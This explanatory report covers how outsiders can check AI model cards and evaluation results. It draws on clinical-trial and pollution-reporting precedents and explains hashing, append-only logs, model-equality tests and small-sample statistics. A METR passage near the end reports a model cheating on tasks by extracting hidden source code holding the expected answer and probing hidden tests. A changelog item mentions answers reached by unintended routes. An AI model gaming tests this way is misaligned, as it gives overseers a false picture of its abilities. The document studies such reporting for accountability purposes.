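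The same data contain an error that anyone could have noticed. Colgate-Palmolive had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, which is extremely unlikely. Decker and Ottaviani assumed the company had meant "0.05 or less" and dropped its trials from their sample. Outsiders cannot correct the error themselves, because they cannot edit a sponsor's entry and would need the underlying figures to know the true values.

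Registers in other fields have a weaker record. Decker and Ottaviani cite work on economics experiments in which registration alone made no difference to signs of selective reporting, but a complete analysis plan seemed to reduce them. If a register entry defines the outcome vaguely, a researcher can still choose which results to report.

Who pays for a test also affects what gets published. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the sample, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

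Oostrom found little sign that companies had designed the trials to favour their drugs, at least in features she could observe, such as dose, length and the patients' age. Most of the difference disappeared when she added unpublished trials, because companies had been publishing their successes and not their failures. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration in advance, although attitudes to transparency were changing in other ways too.

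AI developers also test their own products and choose what to publish, so model cards may have the same bias. If it works as it did in Oostrom's trials, a reader could find every test in a model card fair and still come away with too favourable a picture of the model.

### Toxic releases and air monitors

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 so that people could find out what nearby factories were releasing. The factories supply the numbers, and more than 21,000 industrial sites now report each year. A company gets credit for reporting a large fall in emissions, and most neighbours cannot measure the air themselves to check the report.

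De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air releases that factories reported with readings from Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pollution monitors. Factories had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always record similar ones. Wind, traffic or another plant can affect a monitor's reading, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a particular factory lied. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt some of the reported drops, and it required data beyond the factories' own reports.

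Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found figures in the EPA's data that seemed to show dangerous emissions and flagrant misconduct by a company. When its reporters investigated, they concluded that "none of it was true." The figures had been on the agency's website for anyone to see, but public access had led to no outcry or enforcement and had not exposed the mistake.

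The EPA checks the reports itself rather than relying on the public to catch such things. According to the EPA, staff contact selected factories about their reports each summer, concentrating on the largest releases to air and water, the biggest changes from the year before and the highest risk scores. They do more checks the following spring. These checks seem like they should catch a frightening figure, so ProPublica's example suggests that even targeted official checks can miss large errors. But an official who telephones a factory can at least ask for an explanation, which a reader of the website usually cannot do.

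### How far frontier AI records meet the same conditions

Inspection worked best in these cases when outsiders had something to compare an entry with. DeVito and colleagues needed only the dates in the registry to show that a trial was late, but de Marchi and Hamilton needed independent air monitors to question a factory's figures.

An AI model's launch is the nearest equivalent to a trial's due date. The transparency report is due by then, so anybody can check whether one has appeared. Readers should therefore be fairly good at catching a missing report if they know that the model is large enough for the law to cover it. But they may not know, because neither California nor New York has to publish a list of frontier models. Researchers misjudged compliance with the 2007 trials law for years because the registry lacked the fields they needed to tell which trials the law covered.

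A test result is harder to check. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, much as the EPA runs its own monitors, but a different test harness may produce a different score. They can't test a model that only the developer's staff use, and they can't compare a confidential incident report with what they know about the event.

Compared with clinical trial registries, AI records are weakest at committing developers in advance to what they will report. A trial's sponsor names its primary outcome before the trial begins, and the registry keeps a record of every later change. Developers usually publish a model card after seeing all the results. Suppose a developer plans five tests of its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the model stays below the danger threshold in four of them. The developer can report only those four. If it had published the list of five before testing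 began, readers would know to ask about the fifth.

The frontier AI framework partly achieves this, because a large developer must describe its capability thresholds there. A reader can check whether the threshold in a new model card matches the one in the existing framework. But the framework need not list the particular tests, the number of attempts or the score that would count as crossing the threshold. The developer may also change the framework. If it changed a threshold shortly before a launch, its stated reasons are worth reading closely. Without a version history like the one on ClinicalTrials.gov, a reader may need to have saved the older text.

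Readers with a motive to check are probably easier to find in AI than in most fields, because rival companies, academics, journalists and worried customers all have reasons to look for mistakes. But they lack a convenient record. Model cards are scattered across company websites, and each has its own choice of tests, whereas the Oxford group could download every trial in a common format and recalculate the results by computer. There are only a few large developers, though, so a determined person could read all of their model cards, which nobody could do with 316,342 trials.

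The duty to correct errors is weaker. Trial sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, and DeVito and colleagues point out that if a wrong date makes a trial appear overdue, the sponsor is still in breach. That gives it a reason to fix the date. New York's daily penalty for uncorrected false information also encourages correction, but only of the disclosure statement.

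California protects the accuracy of model cards mainly by banning false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith. If a developer publishes a wrong score in good faith in March and discovers the mistake in June, it is unclear whether leaving the score on the website breaks the law. A reader who finds the mistake first can write to the developer or try to interest the Attorney General.

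The trials law also allows larger fines than California's law, which caps them at $1 million per violation. By the time of the survey of academic centres, the maximum fine had risen to $14,724 per trial per day, which would exceed California's cap after 68 days. It is also easier to prove that a result is late than that a statement about catastrophic risk is materially false. Even so, the FDA's list showed no fines almost a decade after the rule took effect. A developer deciding how carefully to check its model card will therefore consider whether California's Attorney General is any more willing to sue.

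## Checking that a record is genuine and describes the model in use

Anyone can use free tools to check whether a model card is the text the developer published, if somebody saved a copy at the time. Checking that the card describes the model in use is fairly easy for models that people can download. Outsiders can only partly check this for models that run only on a company's servers, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

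### Late cards and altered ones

The best place to start is the developer's own website, because anybody can edit a copy and post it elsewhere. The reader should note the document's date, look for a list of changes, and compare the text with an older, dated snapshot of the page from a service such as the Internet Archive.

Even establishing when a model's documentation was published can take some work. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it had still not appeared, and that OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks late. Fortune (2025) later reported that Google's six-page card came three weeks after the preview, in an article on British lawmakers who accused the company of a breach of trust. Google had promised at an international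 summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

A copy of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on another website gives a publication date of 16 April. This fits with *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a news article about the card from 17 April. But Google DeepMind's own index, *Model cards*, lists only "Updated 27 June 2025" for this model, so it doesn't show when the first version came out. The original publication date matters more now that California requires a transparency report by the day of release.

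Changes after publication are harder to spot. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used Internet Archive snapshots to track OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, first published on 3 September 2026. OpenAI withdrew the post, republished it with different figures, and then changed some of those figures again.

| Figure in OpenAI's post | First snapshot | Later version | 4 September |
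|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor), hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cyberattack test) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance of the available models. Some of the changes raised the scores of two models from Anthropic, a competitor, by a point or two on a healthcare test. The snapshots show what was public and roughly when, but not whether OpenAI was correcting errors or looking for flattering numbers. The hallucination rate, for instance, was still 4.2 per cent at 3:11 p.m. and had become 2 per cent by 5:20 p.m. Comparing only the first version with the next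 day's would have shown no change in that rate.

Anthropic makes this easier by putting a dated changelog at the front of its revised cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists four rounds of changes between 6 February and 6 March 2026. The changes lowered four test scores, each by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and raised none. Three of the four fell because an improved detection method found more cases in which the model reached an answer by an unintended route. The log gives the old and new figures each time, so a reader can judge the correction without finding the earlier card.

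Other corrections have been more than housekeeping:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had said that the company trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. The changelog admits that it had also trained on the public test set, although the reported scores came from a separate set.
- The day after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report.
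- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had given the limit for one test as a million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The real budget was unlimited.

One weakness of a changelog is that the developer writes it. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after releasing the models. According to a mirror of the card (2026), Anthropic had, among other changes, altered how certain safeguards behaved and replaced the passages describing them. A reader's comment posted on the discussion site Hacker News on the day of release quotes the original card as saying that the safeguards, which limited Claude's help with building frontier models, "will not be visible to the user". A comment is poor evidence of what a 200-page PDF contained, so anyone who wanted to rely on the old wording would need to find the old file.

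Readers can also use old files to check the changelog. An earlier copy of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 is genuine, but its log stops at 10 February and it lacks the two later rounds of corrections. A reader can compare it with the newer copy to look for differences that the newer log leaves out.

Some outside services collect such copies. ConductAtlas, which monitors changes to companies' published policies, captured the Claude Sonnet 5 card on 8 July and again on 14 July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model had no changelog when it was released in June, but the second capture has one with an entry for 10 July. ConductAtlas (2026) reports 251 changed sentences and no apparent change to the safety findings on its comparison page, but it also reports that it could not compare the text of the two PDFs, so the summary deserves little trust. The page also gives a 64-digit code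 identifying each file, which is more useful than the summary.

### Hashes, timestamps and append-only logs

Each of those codes appears to be a hash, a short string that a formula computes from a file of any size. A widely used formula called SHA-256 produces 64 digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. To check a saved model card, a reader runs it through a hashing program, which most computers already have, and compares the result with a hash that someone recorded earlier. If the two match, the saved file is identical to the one hashed earlier.

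A mismatch is less informative, because changes unrelated to the disclosure can also alter the hash. In August 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new hash for the web page of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, although it reported that OpenAI had changed only the header and a list of related articles. Hashing a PDF avoids some of these false alarms, but resaving it in different software can still alter its hash.

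The source of the recorded hash also matters, because a developer that displays it beside the card can replace both together. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The developer signs the card's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check shows that whoever holds the private key approved this exact file. It doesn't show when they approved it, because the developer can write any date into a document it signs.

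For the date, the developer or a reader can go to an independent timestamping service:

1. The applicant sends the service the hash of the card, and can keep the card itself private.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together.
3. A later reader hashes the card, confirms that the result matches the hash in the timestamp, and checks the service's signature.

A timestamp shows that a file existed by the stated time, as long as the timestamping service is honest and its key is secure. A company that added a sentence to its model card a month after launch could not get a launch-day timestamp for the new text. But it could have timestamped two versions on launch day, one with the sentence and one without, and later presented whichever suited it.

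An append-only log makes that trick visible, because everyone can see what the company entered. The log's operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called the root.

Suppose a log contains eight model cards. The operator hashes each card, giving h1 to h8. It then joins each pair of neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, so that h1 and h2 produce h12, h3 and h4 produce h34, and so on. It combines the four new hashes in the same way to get h1234 and h5678, then combines those two to get the root. Finally, the operator signs and publishes the root.

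A reader who has the third card and the root can now check that the card is in the log without seeing the other seven. The operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The reader does the rest:

1. Hash the card to get h3.
2. Join h3 to h4 and hash the pair to get h34.
3. Join h12 to h34 and hash the pair to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 to h5678, hash the pair, and compare the result with the published root.

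Changing even one word of the card changes h3 and every hash above it, including the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes.

The reader can also check that the operator has not rewritten the log as it grew. If eight more cards are added to the first eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of the new eight. Someone who kept the old root needs only the combined hash of the new eight to confirm that the first eight cards are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes. A dishonest operator's best remaining option is to keep two logs and show different roots to different people. To detect this, readers or monitoring groups have to compare the roots they receive.

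A log can't show whether a card is true. If a developer enters a card saying that its model failed a cyberattack test that it passed, the log will preserve the false statement. A Merkle proof has the same limit as a certified copy, although it relies on arithmetic rather than an official's word. It also can't show that the developer entered every card it should have. SB 53 does not require a log, but one would be a cheap way to provide the version histories that model cards lack, and it would be small because there are only a few large developers.

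### Proving later what a withheld document said

Hashes are also useful for documents that the public can't read. Suppose an outside firm writes a report on a model's hacking abilities, and the developer withholds it because the details would help criminals. The developer can still publish the report's hash in the model card on release day, because nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash. If a court or an auditor obtains the report two years later, it can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash to confirm that nobody has changed the report since release.

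The developer has to keep the original file, because a fresh export from the same word processor may have a different hash. If the document is short, an outsider may be able to guess its contents. For example, if the withheld text is either "threshold crossed" or "threshold not crossed", an outsider can hash both phrases and see which one matches. The usual defence is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it and to reveal the string along with the document. If the developer expects to release only some pages, it can hash each page separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that a reader can check one page without seeing the rest.

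The same method could give AI records some of the advance commitment that clinical trials have and AI records lack. Before testing began, a developer could log the hash of its list of planned tests, then reveal the list with the results. The developer could cheat by logging several lists and revealing the most convenient one, but people could see the extra entries in the log and ask about them.

### Why the tested model may not be the released one

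Even an unaltered card can describe a different model from the one people use. Developers test models repeatedly during training, so earlier versions usually have results too. Anthropic is unusually clear about which versions of Opus 4.6 it tested. They included several snapshots, some of them "helpful-only" ones without safeguards or other training against harmful behaviour. The results generally come from the final model unless otherwise stated in the card, but for many of the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot.

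Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to judge how dangerous a model could be, because it is more likely to overstate the released model's abilities than to understate them. A helpful-only model may also reveal skills that the released model would refuse to use. But reporting only the highest score would mislead a customer who wanted to know how well the product performs. Understatement is the greater worry for the outside firm's cyberattack test in the earlier example. If the firm tested an early snapshot that refused half the tasks, the finished model could be more capable than the card suggests.

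The model tested and the model in use can differ in their settings as well as their snapshots. OpenAI briefly gave GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench as 11.5 per cent, but that score reflected a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Forlini reported that the company was considering a return to 5.5 per cent for this reason.

The model behind a name can also change after release. Many services offer a model under a general name and later switch that name to newer versions. Dated names should be more reliable, though even they may not stay fixed. In May 2025, users of Google's developer forum, including H_Express, complained that Google had redirected the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview dated 25 March to a later version. This is the users' account, not Google's, but it is a good reason to check a provider's policy on dated names before relying on one. Updates too small to require a new transparency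 report may never appear in any card.

Published test results also name models inconsistently. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models and found that different sources may call one model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Without a way to link the names, results for one model end up in separate records. The opposite mistake, treating two versions as one because they share a short name, is at least as dangerous for someone checking a model card.

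The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one involved Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers. The experimental version ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

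LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The drop of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since the scores of neighbouring models were often very close, as The Decoder noted. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, The Decoder reported.

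Meta also had many versions to choose from. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the release. They also found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one available to customers. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.

Meta's announcement included the words "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have caught the problem on the first day. LMArena could confirm it within a week because Meta had released the model's weights, which anyone could download and test. If the model had existed only on Meta's servers, LMArena would have had to take the company's word for which version it was testing.

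### Comparing files and comparing answers

Downloadable weights allow the most reliable identity check. The reader hashes each of the model's files, of which a large model usually has several, and compares the results with the hashes that the developer published. If they all match, the reader has exactly the developer's model. If they don't, somebody may have tampered with the files or just converted them to another format. A match links the files to the model card only if the card also gives the hashes of the weights that the developer tested. If Meta and LMArena had published the hash of the leaderboard version, anyone with the released files could have seen that the two were different.

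Many people use even open models through a provider's service, where they see only the answers. A provider might save money by quantising the model (storing its weights less precisely) or by substituting a cheaper one. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing single answers doesn't help detect such changes. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead compared a large set of answers from a trusted copy of the model with a large set from the provider, using the same prompts and settings. They tested whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

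The version of the test that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the provider match at 14, and one from each match at 10. The measure of difference is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. It should be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model. To check whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can mix the two sets, split them at random many times, and see how often the random splits give a difference at least as large.

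With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a model's output.) It detected almost every swap of one model for another, but was less reliable when the two were closely related, at about 75 per cent for pairs within the Llama family. It also detected slight retraining more than half the time.

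Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tested each service ten times at a strict significance level and flagged it only if it failed at least half the time. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, far more than chance would explain. One of Perplexity's services differed from the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and the paper declares this as a conflict of interest. Together AI passed every test.

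A failed test shows a difference but not its cause, and most of these providers may have been running the model at lower precision or with the wrong settings. A provider might also recognise an unusual set of test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a method that is harder to detect. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester needs only one answer per prompt from the provider and ranks it against about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the provider is using the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

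The other problem is false accusation. Honest providers choose different settings for randomness, add penalties for repetition or insert their own instructions, and all of these change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for a wide range of such settings. It found that when both earlier tests were calibrated to that range and used 200 requests, they failed completely to detect a provider that replaced one answer in ten.

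The company's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, as a change in settings usually does, and then counts the answers that still look out of place. At the same 10 per cent rate, it caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7 per cent of the time, though TokenRhythm judged them honest from the providers' documentation and a short test of their settings.

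The method performed worst in the case that matters most for checking a model card, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected a 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected a 25 per cent substitution only 7 per cent of the time. Two consecutive versions from one developer can evidently be too similar for this kind of test to distinguish, yet the newer one may have different safeguards or pass a hacking test that the older one failed.

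Researchers are trying other signals. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools a model selects, and it distinguished the two versions in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display, because outside auditors often have access only to the ordinary user interface. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines resellers, called relays, and covers Claude and GPT models whose weights are not public.

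For those closed models, the trusted answers have to come from the developer's own service, so the comparison can detect a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model but not a developer that releases a different model from the one it tested. If OpenAI or Anthropic tested one checkpoint and released another, outsiders would have no answers from the tested checkpoint to use in the comparison. The developer could publish a few hundred of the tested model's answers with the card, although readers would have to trust that they came from that model. Running the tests on attested hardware, which can prove what software a machine has loaded, may eventually be a better solution.

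Until then, an outsider can only detect later changes. Gao and colleagues point out that their test also works with a service's own earlier answers as the reference. A hospital that depends on a closed model could save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day the card comes out, along with the full model name and settings, and rerun the prompts every month. If the answers shift, the hospital would have good reason to ask the developer whether the card still applies.

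## Checking published evaluation results

A genuine model card that describes the right model can still contain a wrong test result, or a correct one that means less than it appears to. A reader can check a result in four steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, including the model, the test, the score and the conditions.
2. List what somebody would need to run the test again: the test items, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the model version.
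3. Mark which of these the developer or tester has published.
4. Look for a run by somebody else.

A published evaluation often supports a narrower claim than the headlines about it. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI said it could not be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system, so the result does not show that the model can break into any company.

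AISI published the number of attempts, what counted as success and the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Most published results include much less detail than this. To repeat the test, an outsider would also need the simulated network and the same version of the model.

### How much developers disclose

Reuel and colleagues checked whether the test results in their database included the minimum settings needed to repeat each test. For all tests, these were the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. Agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, also required the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting. None of the agentic results included the plan or the limits.

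Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Across the 180 combinations of model and test for which both had reported results, outsiders had supplied an average of 16.6 per cent of these settings and developers 0.0 per cent. Some of the missing settings may be in PDFs that never reached the database, so the true figure for developers is probably a little above zero. But the list of basic settings is short and leaves out the computer hardware, for example, so a result with every setting filled in might still be hard to reproduce.

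Developers look much better in studies that count the topics their documentation covers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models against a list of subjects, with extra weight for safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60 per cent. The documentation lost the most points on deception, hallucination and child safety. Three language models scored the documents by majority vote, at a total cost of less than $3. They judged whether the documents covered a subject in detail, so a detailed but false account of a test would earn full marks. Mamirov and colleagues point out that the better-known Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, relies on information that developers supply.

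A company could therefore get a high score for transparency without publishing one result that an outsider could repeat. Other studies have found the same gap between mentioning safety and documenting a test:

- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. All but two had a model card, and 75.2 per cent had fields about safety. These often held only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anybody had tested it. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.
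- Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from guidelines on AI ethics. All ten discussed the quality of the model's training or testing, but only one gave details of an audit.
- Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary that ties each score to its test, metric and prompting method. When they filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, they could not state the metric for six of its 11 ability tests. The sections for safety tests and outside assessments were empty.

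Most of these samples consist of open models, many of them far below the legal threshold for a frontier model. The largest developers publish much longer documents, but length alone doesn't help with step three, because a reader still has to find the five items on the list for the particular score being checked.

### Looking for a second run

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 combinations of model and test in their database had results from only one party. Where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases.

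A disagreement between the two scores doesn't show that either is wrong. The testers may have used different prompts, harnesses or limits, and the 5 per cent threshold doesn't allow for chance. But a reader who finds an outside score well below the developer's can ask the developer what it did differently.

Some outside testers deliberately use a different set-up from the developer's. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, gives every model the same plain harness when it runs a coding test called SWE-Bench Pro, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it may also give a model a lower score than its developer obtained with a harness built for that model, even if the developer reported its score honestly.

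### What ten attempts can show

A month after the first network test, AISI had results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. Ten attempts with each version are too few to tell whether the underlying success rate doubled.

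The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in ten, the exact method finds the two ends as follows. The lower end is the rate p at which a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 3 to k = 10

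Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten attempts succeed. The solution is about 7 per cent. The upper end is the rate at which the model would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 65 per cent. The same calculation gives these intervals for other counts:

| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
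| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

The confidence intervals for three and six successes in ten attempts overlap widely. But two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is better to compare the results directly. The two versions had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally capable, the newer one would get six or more of those nine by luck about 18 per cent of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

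The newer version is probably better, but the two success counts alone are not enough to show that. AISI also found that the newer version solved a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved it before. AISI also recorded how many steps a model completed on each attempt, which uses more of the data than a count of complete successes. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on the first network, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

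The same caution applies to ties. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts, as Mythos did. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that the two models had reached a similar level. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who cite the models' similar results on a range of tests as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. They need that range of tests because two scores of three in ten are compatible with one model succeeding 10 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent.

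Small samples are most misleading when the reported result is a failure. Suppose a developer runs a hacking task ten times, the model never succeeds, and the developer writes in the model card that the task is beyond the model's abilities. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts would fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). An attacker who can try 20 times with the same model has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Readers need the number of attempts to see this, and model cards do not always include it.

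### One model with several true scores

More attempts would not remove the differences that come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the foundation that runs it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

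| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All 12 scores are correct, and they come from one model on one test. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, with the 99.9 per cent run at about $19,000 and the 62.7 per cent run at about $26,000.

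Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all the same way. A customer whose product includes OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the Provider Adapter score. The higher score is again the cautious choice for judging danger.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

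OpenAI's launch page has a similar problem. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96 per cent of levels, but the quotation leaves out the harness, which was the Provider Adapter. The baseline is also easy to misread. It is the median number of moves among people who finished the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles.

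Scoring rules can affect a result even more than the harness does. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

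METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

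None of the three rules is plainly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model never did. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A model card that gave only "11.3 hours" would be accurate, but it would not show readers how much the figure depended on the treatment of cheating.

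### When the test is faulty

A result can be repeatable and precise but still wrong if the test contains errors. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 found serious errors in widely used coding tests. Developers and investors cite scores on these tests as signs of progress, and OpenAI also uses them in judging whether a model is safe to release.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and has to fix the bug. It passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created the collection in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones.

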